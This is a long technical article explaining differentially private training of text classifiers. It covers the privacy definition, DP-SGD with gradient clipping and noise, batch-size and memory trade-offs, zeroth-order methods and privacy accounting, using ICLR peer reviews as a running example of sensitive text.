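# Differentially private learning from sensitive text: how the privacy budget trades against classification accuracy

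## Private text, classifiers and the differential privacy guarantee

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record in a dataset can change what is released from it. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 with confidential statistical databases in mind, and the US Census Bureau was the first to deploy it, according to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025). Researchers have since applied it to machine learning, including the training of text classifiers. A text classifier learns from labelled documents how to label new ones. For example, it might sort scientific abstracts by subject or clinical notes by diagnosis. Many document collections of this kind are confidential, and differential privacy offers a way to learn from them. It works by adding random noise, which reduces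 accuracy. A number called the privacy budget, written ε, controls this trade-off. A smaller ε means more privacy and usually a worse classifier.

### What a trained model gives away

A trained model can sometimes reveal the private text it learned from, even if the documents themselves are never released. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2022) review the known attacks in *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing* and note that a neural network may completely memorise a rare string in its training text. Embeddings, the numerical representations that models compute from text, also leak information. In one case they describe, attackers with access only to embeddings of medical records could rebuild nearly 70% of the personally identifiable information.

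A classifier can reveal less through its output than a language model, since it returns only a label and perhaps a score for each class. But it usually fits its training documents better than documents outside the training set, and its scores tend to be more confident on them. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a document uses this difference to try to tell whether it was in the training set. If the set consists of notes on patients with one disease, learning that a patient's note is in it reveals the patient's diagnosis.

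### Why deleting names is not enough

The obvious way to protect privacy is to remove names from the documents before training. Peer review is a good test of this method, because most reviewers are protected only by having their names hidden. Scientific conferences keep reviewers anonymous so that they can criticise frankly. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, also publishes the unsigned reviews on the website OpenReview.

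In *Herbert West* (2011), Nanavati, Taylor and colleagues considered an attacker who had served on a programme committee and kept the signed reviews. They trained a very simple classifier on the frequencies of words and short phrases in half of a corpus of reviews by 16 graduate students, and it identified the right writer 82% of the time. Identifying features included a habitual misspelling ("particularily") and a fondness for "Lastly". Translating every review into German and back cut the figure to 62%, but made the reviews much harder to understand.

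Newer attacks do not need the old reviews. Many reviewers also submit papers to the same conference, and in *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) tried to match each anonymous review to the reviewer's own submission. They tested their method on signed reviews from the publishing platform F1000, removing the names and using them to check the matches. The method scores each candidate paper for overlap with the review in content and writing style, and a language model then reads the twenty best candidates. Across 298 reviews, with a median of 414 candidates each, the reviewer's own paper ranked in the top ten 63.4% of the time, compared with 5.3% by chance. With a stronger language model (GPT-6 Astra) in the second stage, it ranked first 56.4% of the time.

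Wang and Luo also had an AI paraphrase the reviews into neutral academic English. This removed more than half of the identifying information in the style but little of that in the content, and the top-ten rate only fell to 49.7%. A reviewer's knowledge and choice of questions are harder to disguise than their writing style. The exact rates probably do not transfer to ICLR, where there are thousands of candidates and whole author teams write the replies to reviewers. One author signs each F1000 reply, which makes style easier to match.

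The problem is not limited to reviews. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a web-searching AI agent partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists. By the researchers' own manual check, it identified nine of them. Timestamps can also help an attacker. According to *Batching of Tasks by Users of Pseudonymous Forums* (2022), reviewers who comment on several papers have a 30.10% chance of doing so within five minutes, which lets an observer link the comments to one person.

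Reviewers' names leaked in late 2025 through a bug in OpenReview. The organisers of ICLR confirmed that someone had used the bug to scrape the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for over 10,000 submissions, about 45% of the conference, and that harassment and offers of bribes to reviewers followed. No training method guards against a bug like that, but the episode gives some idea of how exposure can harm a reviewer.

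### The definition

Redaction fails because nobody can list in advance everything an attacker might know. Differential privacy does not need such a list because it constrains the procedure that produces the output, and its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows.

The unit it protects is the record, which for text normally means one document. Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one record. Let $M$ be a randomised procedure, here usually a training run that takes in a dataset and puts out a classifier. In the now standard form, for which the usual textbook is Dwork and Roth's *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), $M$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$, and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

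$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Adding or removing one document can raise the probability of any outcome to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its original value, plus a small slack δ. The inequality must hold in both directions, so one document cannot make an outcome much rarer either.

The definition leaves open which datasets count as neighbours and what counts as a record. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, count datasets as neighbours when one has an extra record. Other researchers replace a record instead, which amounts to one removal plus one addition, so a procedure with budget ε under the first convention may need 2ε under the second. Klymenko and colleagues note that one could treat a single document as the database and its words as the records, though they think the resulting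 constraint is too strict to be practical. Protecting a single review is also a weaker guarantee than protecting all of a reviewer's reviews, and reviewers at ICLR 2026 wrote about four each on average.

The slack δ has to be small. A procedure that picks one of $n$ documents at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, yet it always exposes somebody. Practitioners therefore set δ below 1/n, which is about 0.00012 for a set of 8,396 reviews.

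### Reading ε = 1 and ε = 8

A post on Ted is writing things, a blog about differential privacy, explains ε through betting odds. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain review was in the training set, and has some prior odds in mind. The attacker then sees the finished classifier. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds times the ratio between the probability of getting this classifier with the review and the probability without it. If δ is zero, the definition caps that ratio at $e^{\varepsilon}$. At ε = 1 the odds can grow by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 8 by a factor of 2,981. The resulting ceilings on the attacker's belief are:

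| Belief before seeing the classifier | Highest belief after, ε = 1 | Highest belief after, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 99.97% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 96.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.027% | 23.0% |

A positive δ loosens these ceilings slightly, since it allows rare outputs that give away more.

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal present the same limit as a constraint on a statistical test. If $P_{FP}$ is the attacker's rate of false alarms and $P_{FN}$ the rate of missed records, then

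$$e^{\varepsilon}P_{FP}+P_{FN}\ge 1-\delta ,$$

and the inequality also holds with the two rates swapped. Take an attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate. At ε = 1 that attacker can detect at most about 2.7% of the records that really were in the set. At ε = 8 the formula permits 99.97%. So the definition on its own promises very little at ε = 8, except against an attacker who starts out with long odds or can afford almost no false alarms. Real attacks usually fall well short of these ceilings, which allow for the most exposed record imaginable and a perfect attacker.

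Differential privacy limits only the difference that one record makes, so whatever the value of ε, it does not stop people from applying conclusions about a group to its members. If a classifier revealed that reviewers of theory papers give lower ratings, people could assume the same of a theorist whose reviews were never in the data. Klymenko and colleagues describe the protection as plausible deniability, meaning that an attacker may still draw inferences but cannot be sure that they rest on a given person's true data.

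### Noise, and what happens to it afterwards

To satisfy the definition, a procedure has to add enough noise to hide any one record, and the amount depends on how much one record can matter. Sensitivity measures this. For a function $f$ that returns a list of numbers, the sensitivity Δ is the largest distance between $f(D)$ and $f(D')$ over all neighbouring datasets. The Gaussian mechanism then releases

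$$f(D)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

which is the true answer plus independent bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ on each number. Xie and colleagues quote an exact condition for the privacy of this release, due to Balle and Wang. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and let $a=\Delta/(2\sigma)$ and $b=\varepsilon\sigma/\Delta$. The release is then (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when

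$$\Phi(a-b)\;\le\;\delta+e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(-a-b).$$

Suppose a conference wants to publish how many of 8,396 reviews gave each of five ratings, and the true counts are 2,870, 2,144, 1,703, 1,629 and 50. Adding or removing a review changes one count by one, so Δ = 1. Solving the condition with δ = 0.0001 gives σ of about 3.2 at ε = 1 and about 0.54 at ε = 8. An older formula, $\sigma=\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$, appears in many texts, including Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal's survey, but its proof covers only ε below 1, and near ε = 1 it gives about a third more noise than necessary. The noise has the same scale for every class, so it distorts the counts of rare classes most. At ε = 1, its standard deviation is about 0.1% of the count of 2,870 but about 6% of the count of 50.

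The sensitivity of a count is easy to determine, but there is no known useful bound on how far one document can move the weights of an ordinary neural network. Private training therefore has to impose one.

Privacy loss accumulates when several computations use the same data, a property called composition. In the simplest case the budgets add, so two releases at ε = 1 are together private at ε = 2. With Gaussian noise, the total is smaller than this sum. Xie and colleagues use the result that $T$ releases with noise σ have exactly the same privacy loss as one release with noise $\sigma/\sqrt T$, so publishing four noisy versions of the rating counts on a fixed budget requires twice the noise in each. Training a network involves hundreds or thousands of such releases, and a method called an accountant converts them into a single ε.

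The other property, post-processing, means that anything someone computes from a private output without using the data again keeps the same privacy guarantee. People can therefore query a privately trained classifier any number of times without weakening the guarantee.

Post-processing can even recover accuracy lost to noise. *On the Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in Peer-Review Data Analysis* (Ding, Shah and Wang, 2020) considers a conference where each paper's scores and the list of reviewers are public, but outsiders don't know who reviewed what. To help research on harsh and lenient reviewers, the organisers want to publish a sorted list of each reviewer's average score, with noise added to protect individuals. The public scores rule out many possible lists, so the algorithm moves the noisy list to the nearest point in a convex set (one without dents or holes) that must contain the true list.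 This never moves the list further from the truth, and it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because it uses only the noisy output and public facts.

Moving the noisy list to the nearest possible one can increase the error, because the possible lists do not form a convex set. Projecting onto the tightest convex set around them works in principle, but Ding and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard, so they used a looser set that allows projection in polynomial time. Their simulations, all on synthetic data, showed considerable gains. The study deals with summary statistics and trains no classifier, but with classifiers, too, applying public knowledge after the noise is added uses no extra privacy budget.

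### Two datasets and three reference points

Xie and colleagues built the peer-review dataset used here as the main test case. They collected the ICLR 2023 reviews from OpenReview and joined three fields from each (the summary of the paper, its strengths and weaknesses, and the summary of the review) into one text. After dropping rare label combinations, they had 8,396 reviews for training, 2,798 for validation and 2,798 for testing. Each review has two labels, which are used for separate classification tasks. The first is the paper's subject area, with 12 classes ranging from "Deep Learning and Representational Learning" (30% of the training reviews) to neuroscience and cognitive science (under 2%). The second is the reviewer's rating, with five classes from "strong reject" to "accept, good paper". The reviews are public, so they only stand in for private text, and Xie and colleagues treat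 the labels as non-private even within the experiment.

Their second dataset has 75,316 training abstracts of medical papers, added to PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, in the first week of August 2023. It has no class labels, and researchers usually report next-word prediction accuracy on it, the share of words that a small language model predicts correctly from the words before. A PubMed score of 30% is therefore not directly comparable to a classifier's accuracy.

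An accuracy figure for a private classifier means little without three others. The majority-class baseline is what one gets by always predicting the commonest label. The no-private-data baseline is the accuracy of a pretrained model that has never seen the private dataset. The non-private ceiling comes from training on the original data with no protection at all. For the ICLR reviews, Xie and colleagues' results supply all three:

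| Task | Majority-class baseline | No-private-data baseline | Non-private ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject area (12 classes) | 30.5% | 34.4% | 65.1% |
| Rating (5 classes) | 32.0% | 42.0% | 50.8% |

The classifier in each case is RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019. For the middle column, it was trained on invented reviews that GPT-3.5 wrote from a prompt naming the area and rating. Stronger models should raise the middle and right-hand columns above these 2024 values.

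The private reviews can add about 31 points of accuracy on subject area but fewer than nine on rating. A private classifier with 44% accuracy on ratings has gained two points from the confidential text, though 44% may look respectable for five classes. When Xie and colleagues trained RoBERTa directly on the reviews with differential privacy at ε = 4, it learned to give the same answer every time and so scored exactly the 30.5% and 32.0% in the left-hand column.

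Accuracy can also hide poor performance on rare classes, so researchers use macro-F1 to detect it. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of documents assigned to the class that belong to it) and recall (the share of the class's documents that the classifier finds). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. A classifier that always predicts "marginally above the acceptance threshold" has an accuracy of 32.0% on the ICLR ratings but a macro-F1 of only 9.7%. Only 17 of the 2,798 test reviews are strong rejects. Missing all of them lowers accuracy by 0.6 points but caps macro-F1 at 80%.

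## Training with clipped and noisy gradients

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. The gradient for a document is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the network's error on that document rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction reduces the error. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradients of a small random batch of documents and steps in the direction opposite to the average. The private version, DP-SGD, caps the length of each document's gradient and adds noise to the sum of the capped gradients. The cap limits each document's influence on the network, which ordinary SGD leaves unbounded.

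*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) set out the standard algorithm. Training normally and adding noise to the finished parameters would ruin the model, because without a cap on each example's influence, the noise would have to allow for the worst case. Earlier researchers had already moved the noise into the gradient steps. Abadi and colleagues contributed a much tighter way to track the total privacy loss, which let them train networks of up to millions of parameters with a single-digit ε. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, their private network reached 97% accuracy at ε = 8 and 90% at ε = 0.5, against 98.3% without privacy.

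### One step on a batch of reviews

Suppose a conference trains a classifier on the 8,396 ICLR reviews, with an expected batch size $B$ of 256. Each step of DP-SGD runs as follows.

1. Include each review in the batch independently with probability $q = B/N = 256/8{,}396 \approx 0.03$. The actual batch size varies around 256.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for every review in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If $g_i$ is longer than the clipping norm $C$, shrink it to length $C$ without changing its direction.
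4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every number in the sum.
6. Divide by the expected batch size, 256.
7. Move the parameters $\theta$ against the result, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$.

In one line, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i\in\text{batch}} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

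Adding or removing one review changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most $C$. The noisy sum is therefore an instance of the Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity $C$, and a noise multiplier of σ means the noise has standard deviation σ$C$. Averaging the noisy sum and updating the parameters are post-processing, so they don't weaken the privacy guarantee. The same holds for the updates of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Most private work on text uses DP-Adam or a close variant.

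The algorithm divides by the expected batch size because dividing by the actual size could leak private information, as Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) point out in *Subsampling is not Magic*. Random sampling also protects privacy, because an attacker who doesn't know whether a review was in a given batch learns less from that step. Many programmers instead shuffle the data and cut it into batches of fixed size. According to McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) in *JAX-Privacy*, which describes a Google library for private training, this hardly affects accuracy but invalidates the guarantee that the accountant computed for random sampling. Abadi and colleagues also shuffled, and assumed random sampling "for ease of analysis". Such mistakes are hard to notice because the code still runs, and a faulty private training run often looks better than a correct one.

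### The length of the noise

With σ = 1 and ten epochs of training, the algorithm takes 328 steps and uses each review ten times on average. A privacy accountant converts these settings to an ε of roughly 3 at δ = 0.0001.

If $d$ is the number of parameters in training, the noise in the averaged gradient consists of $d$ independent numbers with standard deviation $\sigma C/B$, and its length is very close to

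$$\frac{\sigma C\sqrt d}{B}.$$

The signal is the average of the clipped gradients in a batch of 256 reviews. It can be at most $C$ long, and it reaches that length only if every review's gradient is at least $C$ long and all of them point the same way. Training all of RoBERTa-base's parameters, about 125 million, gives noise of length 44$C$. The conference could instead freeze the network and train only a linear layer that turns RoBERTa's 768 output features into scores for the five ratings. This layer has 3,845 parameters, so the noise is only about 0.24$C$ long.

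The length of the noise overstates the harm it does when the whole network is trained. The noise spreads evenly over all directions, so the part of it that lies along the signal has a standard deviation of only $C/256$, however many parameters there are. The rest moves the parameters perpendicular to the signal, which raises the error only to the extent that the error is sensitive to those directions. Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a pretrained model on a new task, seems to depend on few of them. *DPZero* (Zhang, Li et al., 2024) cites evidence that about 200 dimensions suffice for a RoBERTa model with 355 million parameters. The noise also partly cancels over time. Over 328 steps its total length grows by a factor of about 18 (the square root of 328), while a signal that keeps the same direction grows by a factor of 328.

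There is also an error in the other direction. Real reviews disagree, so their gradients partly cancel and the signal is shorter than $C$, perhaps shorter than 0.24$C$ late in training. The comparison is more useful for choosing settings for one model than for choosing between models. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a language model with different batch sizes and found that the signal-to-noise ratio in the first 30 steps closely tracked the final quality. They also found that larger pretrained models do better in private training, even though the noise added to their gradients is longer.

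### What clipping does to the gradient

Noise makes the gradient less precise without favouring any direction, but clipping introduces a bias that doesn't average out over more steps or larger batches. Abadi and colleagues warn that the average clipped gradient may point in a very different direction from the true one.

Clipping can reverse the direction of the average gradient. Suppose $C = 1$ and there are ten reviews. Nine are easy for the classifier, with gradients of length 1 that all point left. The tenth is a strong reject that the classifier gets badly wrong, with a gradient of length 10 that points right. The true average is 0.1 to the right. Clipping shortens the tenth gradient to length 1, so the average becomes 0.8 to the left and the step increases the error on the strong reject. *Adaptive Sigmoid Clipping for Balancing the Direction–Magnitude Mismatch Trade-off* (Moradi Kalarde,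 Bereyhi and colleagues, 2025) traces this mismatch to clipping's use of different scaling factors for long and short gradients.

One can try to separate the damage done by clipping from the damage done by noise by reducing the noise while leaving the clipping in place. *Building a text classifier with Differential Privacy*, a tutorial for Opacus, Meta's library for private training in PyTorch, comes close to this experiment. The tutorial trains the top layers of BERT-base, a relative of RoBERTa, on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The batch size is 32 throughout.

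| Noise multiplier σ | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 70.5% |
| 0.4 | 7.5 | 74.3% |
| 0.3 | 20.7 | 75.8% |
| 0.1 | 2,865 | 78.3% |
| no privacy | none | 85.4% |

Cutting the noise by a factor of ten raised accuracy by about eight points but left the privacy guarantee meaningless, and accuracy was still seven points below that of non-private training. Clipping probably explains part of that gap, but it can't explain all of it. With 7.7 million trained parameters and such small batches, even the noise at σ = 0.1 is nearly nine times as long as the largest possible signal. The tutorial code also sets δ to one over the number of batches. Using the number of records instead would give a smaller δ and a higher ε than the table shows.

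### Choosing the clipping norm

Lowering $C$ reduces the noise, which is proportional to $C$, but distorts the gradient more. Abadi and colleagues suggested setting $C$ to the median length of the unclipped gradients. For language models, Li and colleagues got their best results with a $C$ so small that it clipped almost every gradient. Google DeepMind's *Tutorial of DP-SGD LoRA fine-tuning Gemma3 in Keras on SAMSum dataset* (2025) sets $C$ to 0.001 for a model with 4 billion parameters.

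Once $C$ is small enough to clip every gradient, its exact value hardly matters. Every gradient then has length $C$ after clipping, so halving $C$ halves both the signal and the noise, and a higher learning rate can undo this. *Automatic Clipping* (2022) reports that clipping affected 100% of the gradients at every step with GPT-2, and a large proportion of them in sentence classification with RoBERTa.

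So one may as well drop $C$ and bring all gradients to about the same length. In the form that *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) gives for two such methods, Auto-S and NSGD, each gradient becomes

$$\frac{g}{\|g\|+r},$$

where $r$ is a small positive constant. The result is always shorter than 1, so the sensitivity is 1 and there is one setting fewer to tune. A drawback is that very short gradients, from documents the model already handles well, get multiplied by up to $1/r$. A variant called DP-PSAC replaces the denominator with $\|g\|+r/(\|g\|+r)$, which is close to 1 for the shortest gradients and so doesn't inflate them.

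Normalising works less well when the task is hard. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned image classifiers with many combinations of clipping norm, batch size and learning rate. Auto-S roughly matched a tuned $C$ when the budget was loose or the dataset simple, but did clearly worse on harder datasets at small ε. They explain this by treating clipping as re-weighting the data, in which a small $C$ gives easy examples more influence relative to hard ones. In their hardest setting, $C = 0.1$ slightly helped the easy classes and sharply hurt the hard ones, while $C = 42$ did roughly the reverse.

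Their result contradicts earlier theory, which held that stronger privacy calls for a smaller $C$. Rehn and colleagues derived the value that minimises the expected squared error of the noisy sum in a single step:

$$C^*=\frac{N\cdot G}{N\cdot N+\sigma^2 d}.$$

Here $G$ is the sum of the gradients that are longer than $C^*$, and $N$ is the same sum with each gradient scaled to length 1. More noise raises the denominator and lowers $C^*$, as the theory predicted. But longer gradients raise the numerator, and Rehn and colleagues observed that gradients get longer under tight privacy, because the model fails to learn examples it would have learned with less noise.

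The formula may also help explain why a tiny $C$ seems to work best for language models. Suppose all 256 reviews in a batch have gradients of equal length that point the same way, and σ = 1. For the linear layer with 3,845 parameters, $C^*$ is 94% of that length, so clipping should barely shorten the gradients. For all of RoBERTa-base, it is about 0.05%. The 0.05% figure shouldn't be taken literally, since an update close to zero can have a lower squared error than a noisy one, and the learning rate can scale a short update back up.

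Tuning $C$ is probably worthwhile for the ICLR ratings, where even non-private training reaches only 50.8%, but each trial run on the private reviews also uses up privacy budget. Adaptive clipping avoids the trials by adjusting $C$ during a single run. The best-known version makes a noisy estimate of the share of gradients shorter than $C$, then moves $C$ up or down until that share reaches a target such as one half. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the additional privacy loss as negligible but adds that the method's theoretical properties remain largely unexplored. Rehn and colleagues note that under strong privacy, gradient lengths often fall into two separate clusters, so setting $C$ at a fixed quantile of the whole distribution can be a poor choice.

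Another method, AdaClip, adapts to each parameter. As *DP-MacAdam* (2026) describes it, the algorithm subtracts a running estimate of the mean from each coordinate of the gradient and divides by a running estimate of its scale. It then clips the result, adds noise and reverses the transformation. Coordinates that vary little receive less noise, and this reduction grows with the number of parameters.

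The more recent *SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) adapts $C$ without using extra privacy budget. A gradient shorter than $C$ leaves part of its allowance unused, so SlaClip appends a few numbers to each clipped gradient to record how much is left over. It chooses them so that the extended gradient is still no longer than $C$. The sensitivity therefore stays the same, and the usual noise covers the extra numbers too. Summed over the batch, these numbers give a noisy estimate of how the gradient lengths are distributed below $C$, which the algorithm uses to set $C$ for the next step. The target share of clipped gradients can also change during training. When all methods were tuned under the same protocol and compared at matched privacy budgets, SlaClip had the best or second-best private accuracy in every setting tested, and it depended less on the starting value of $C$.

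### Why private training uses large batches

DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to the sum of the clipped gradients whatever the batch size, then divides by the batch size, so a larger batch has less noise in its average gradient. In the Opacus tutorial, cutting the batch from 32 to 8 at σ = 0.4 lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 67.3%, although ε also fell from 7.5 to 5.9.

The comparison is less one-sided at a fixed ε. In larger batches each review takes part in more steps, and σ has to rise to compensate. Räisä and colleagues split the variance of each coordinate of the gradient, scaled up to the whole dataset and with $C = 1$, into two parts:

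$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{q^2}\operatorname{Var}(G_q)}_{\text{random choice of batch}}+\underbrace{\left(\frac{\sigma}{q}\right)^2}_{\text{privacy noise}},$$

where $G_q$ is the sum of the clipped gradients in that coordinate. The first part always shrinks as $q$ grows. They proved that, as the number of steps goes to infinity, the σ needed for a given ε becomes proportional to $q$, so the second part stops depending on the batch size. With fewer steps it still falls as the batch grows. In the ICLR example, keeping the 328 steps and raising the batch from 256 to 1,024 requires a σ of about 2.8 for the same ε of roughly 3. Since the divisor is four times as large, the noise in the average drops by about 30%. The price is four times as much computation, since the training now runs for 40 epochs.

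Li and colleagues found that larger batches almost always gave better results when the number of steps was fixed. But computing time usually limits the number of epochs, and doubling the batch then halves the number of steps. Even under this limit, they got the best results on a task of turning tables into sentences at ε = 3 by combining large batches with a large learning rate. The small batches and small learning rates that are standard for non-private fine-tuning did considerably worse. They also report that poorly chosen settings can leave a private model performing about as well as one with random parameters. Unsuitable settings may be part of the reason Xie and colleagues' RoBERTa learned to give every ICLR review the same label at ε = 4.

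Rehn and colleagues reached a more qualified conclusion for a fixed number of epochs. They found that when ε is small, the cumulative noise $\sigma\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps is nearly constant across a wide range of batch sizes, so a smaller batch allows more steps with almost no added noise. They recommend the smallest batch that keeps the cumulative noise near its minimum, as long as the number of steps doesn't fall too low. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, training needed at least about 20 steps. Ten epochs on the ICLR reviews with full-dataset batches would give only ten. The oldest rule of thumb, Abadi and colleagues' batch of about $\sqrt N$, would give a batch of 92 reviews, which is probably too few for fine-tuning a large model.

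Very large batches can also lower accuracy themselves. *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (2024) reports that accuracy on the image dataset ImageNet fell notably as the batch grew, even with the number of steps and the noise in the averaged gradient held constant. Non-private training has a similar problem, and the paper suggests borrowing the remedies developed there.

### The cost of one gradient per review

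In ordinary training, backpropagation works backwards through the network to compute the summed gradient for the whole batch directly, without computing each document's gradient separately. DP-SGD has to clip each review's gradient before summing, and the obvious way is to store one gradient per review. For RoBERTa-base at four bytes per number, that takes half a gigabyte per review and 128 gigabytes for a batch of 256, far more memory than most graphics processors have.

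The simplest remedy is to compute and clip gradients for a few reviews at a time, keep only their running sum, and add noise once at the end. In Opacus, these small groups are called virtual batches. Google DeepMind's tutorial builds an effective batch of 1,024 from 64 groups of 16. The result is mathematically the same as with one large batch, but small groups use the hardware inefficiently.

Ghost clipping, which Li and colleagues developed for language models from earlier work, avoids storing individual gradients at all. It relies on the fact that clipping needs only the length of each gradient. In a linear layer, the gradient for one document is a sum over its words (strictly, tokens) of products $h_t a_t^\top$, where $a_t$ is the input to the layer at word $t$ and $h_t$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output there. The squared length of that sum is

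$$\sum_{s,t}(a_s\cdot a_t)(h_s\cdot h_t),$$

and the program can compute this from quantities that backpropagation produces anyway. From the lengths it works out each document's scaling factor $c_i=\min(1, C/\|g_i\|)$. It then multiplies each document's error by $c_i$ and runs backpropagation again on the total, which yields the sum of the clipped gradients. Memory use is almost the same as in non-private training, at the cost of a second backward pass. Kong and Muñoz Medina extended the idea from linear operations to arbitrary ones in *A Unified Fast Gradient Clipping Framework for DP-SGD*.

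Opacus offers ghost clipping. McKenna and colleagues decided against it for JAX Privacy, the counterpart for Google's JAX framework, because it requires special code for each type of layer and takes expertise to verify. Their library processes small groups of examples in parallel, with a group size the user can set. On a single consumer graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, a private transformer of about 100 million parameters, close to the size of RoBERTa-base, processed 37 examples a second, compared with 60 without privacy. At those speeds, ten epochs on the ICLR reviews would take 38 minutes instead of 23, and longer for long texts. For small and medium transformers, Opacus in its default configuration ran at about 64% of the speed of ordinary PyTorch. For some image networks, the overhead was more than tenfold.

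*Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (ICML 2026) saves memory by replacing each gradient's exact length with a random estimate. If the estimate is too low, the clipped gradient can be longer than $C$, so the privacy analysis has to allow for this. The required noise multipliers are still competitive with those for exact clipping. On long-document tasks, including classification, a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained this way did as well as one trained with the standard method.

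### Training without backpropagation

Zeroth-order methods train a network without computing gradients. They shift the parameters slightly in a random direction, check whether the error rises or falls, and update the parameters accordingly. They need only forward passes, which compute the network's output, so they store nothing for a backward pass.

Zhang and colleagues' DPZero is a private version. At each step the algorithm draws a random direction $u$ and computes, for every document $i$, the error $f_i$ at two points on either side of the current parameters. The difference gives the slope of the error along $u$, which is a single number. The algorithm clips that number, averages over the $n$ documents, adds noise and moves along $u$:

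$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{clip}_C\!\left(\frac{f_i(\theta_t+\lambda u)-f_i(\theta_t-\lambda u)}{2\lambda}\right)+z\right)u,$$

where λ is a small distance and $z$ is one Gaussian random number. The direction comes from a random number generator and contains nothing private, so only the slope needs noise. DP-SGD on RoBERTa-base adds 125 million random numbers per step, and DPZero adds one. Clipping is almost free as well, because the program already has a separate error for each document.

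Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a RoBERTa model with 355 million parameters, using 512 training examples per class. AdamW is a common variant of Adam, and MeZO is the non-private zeroth-order method that DPZero builds on. The table gives accuracy in percent for six text classification tasks.

| Task | AdamW, no privacy | DP-AdamW, ε = 2 | MeZO, no privacy | DPZero, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
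| SST-2 (sentiment, 2 classes) | 93.1 | 90.5 | 92.5 | 91.8 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, 5 classes) | 56.6 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 47.1 |
| SNLI (inference, 3 classes) | 86.4 | 74.6 | 80.4 | 73.6 |
| MNLI (inference, 3 classes) | 81.4 | 70.3 | 69.2 | 62.7 |
| RTE (inference, 2 classes) | 83.6 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| TREC (question topic, 6 classes) | 95.9 | 85.0 | 88.9 | 82.0 |

DPZero loses less accuracy to privacy than DP-AdamW, but mostly because its accuracy without privacy is lower. On MNLI, privacy reduces DPZero's accuracy by 6.5 points and DP-AdamW's by 11.1, yet DPZero still ends up nearly eight points behind. DPZero is ahead only on SST-2, by about a point, which is within the variation between runs.

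DPZero's main advantage is therefore its low memory use. It needed 2.7 gigabytes on SST-2, against 17 for DP-AdamW, and on a 24-gigabyte card it could fine-tune a model with 6.7 billion parameters, where gradient-based methods ran out of memory at 1.3 billion. Each step was also six times faster, but DPZero needed 10,000 steps instead of 1,000, so the whole run on SST-2 comes to about 58 minutes, compared with 35. *PACZero* (2026) notes that every published zeroth-order method with a differential privacy guarantee still loses much of its accuracy when ε is small, and it addresses this by using a different definition of privacy.

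## Privacy accounting: from noise to a reported ε

A privacy accountant computes a single ε, at a chosen δ, from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T of a DP-SGD run. For the same run, the accounting methods below give values of ε between 3 and 2,800.

The run from the previous section took 328 steps on the 8,396 ICLR reviews with an expected batch size of 256 and σ = 1, so q = 256/8,396 ≈ 0.0305. The target δ is $10^{-5}$, a common choice for datasets of this size and a tenth of the value used so far.

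### Adding up the steps

The simplest method, basic composition, adds up the ε values of all the steps and, separately, their δ values. For a total δ of $10^{-5}$, each of the 328 steps may use a δ of about $3\times10^{-8}$. At σ = 1, the exact condition for the Gaussian mechanism then gives ε ≈ 5.6 per step, or about 1,830 in total.

This ignores the extra protection that comes from drawing the batches at random. The standard result on this, called amplification by subsampling, appears in Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*. If a step is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the records in its batch, then for the whole dataset it satisfies the definition with

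$$\varepsilon'=\ln\!\left(1+q\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\right),\qquad \delta'=q\,\delta .$$

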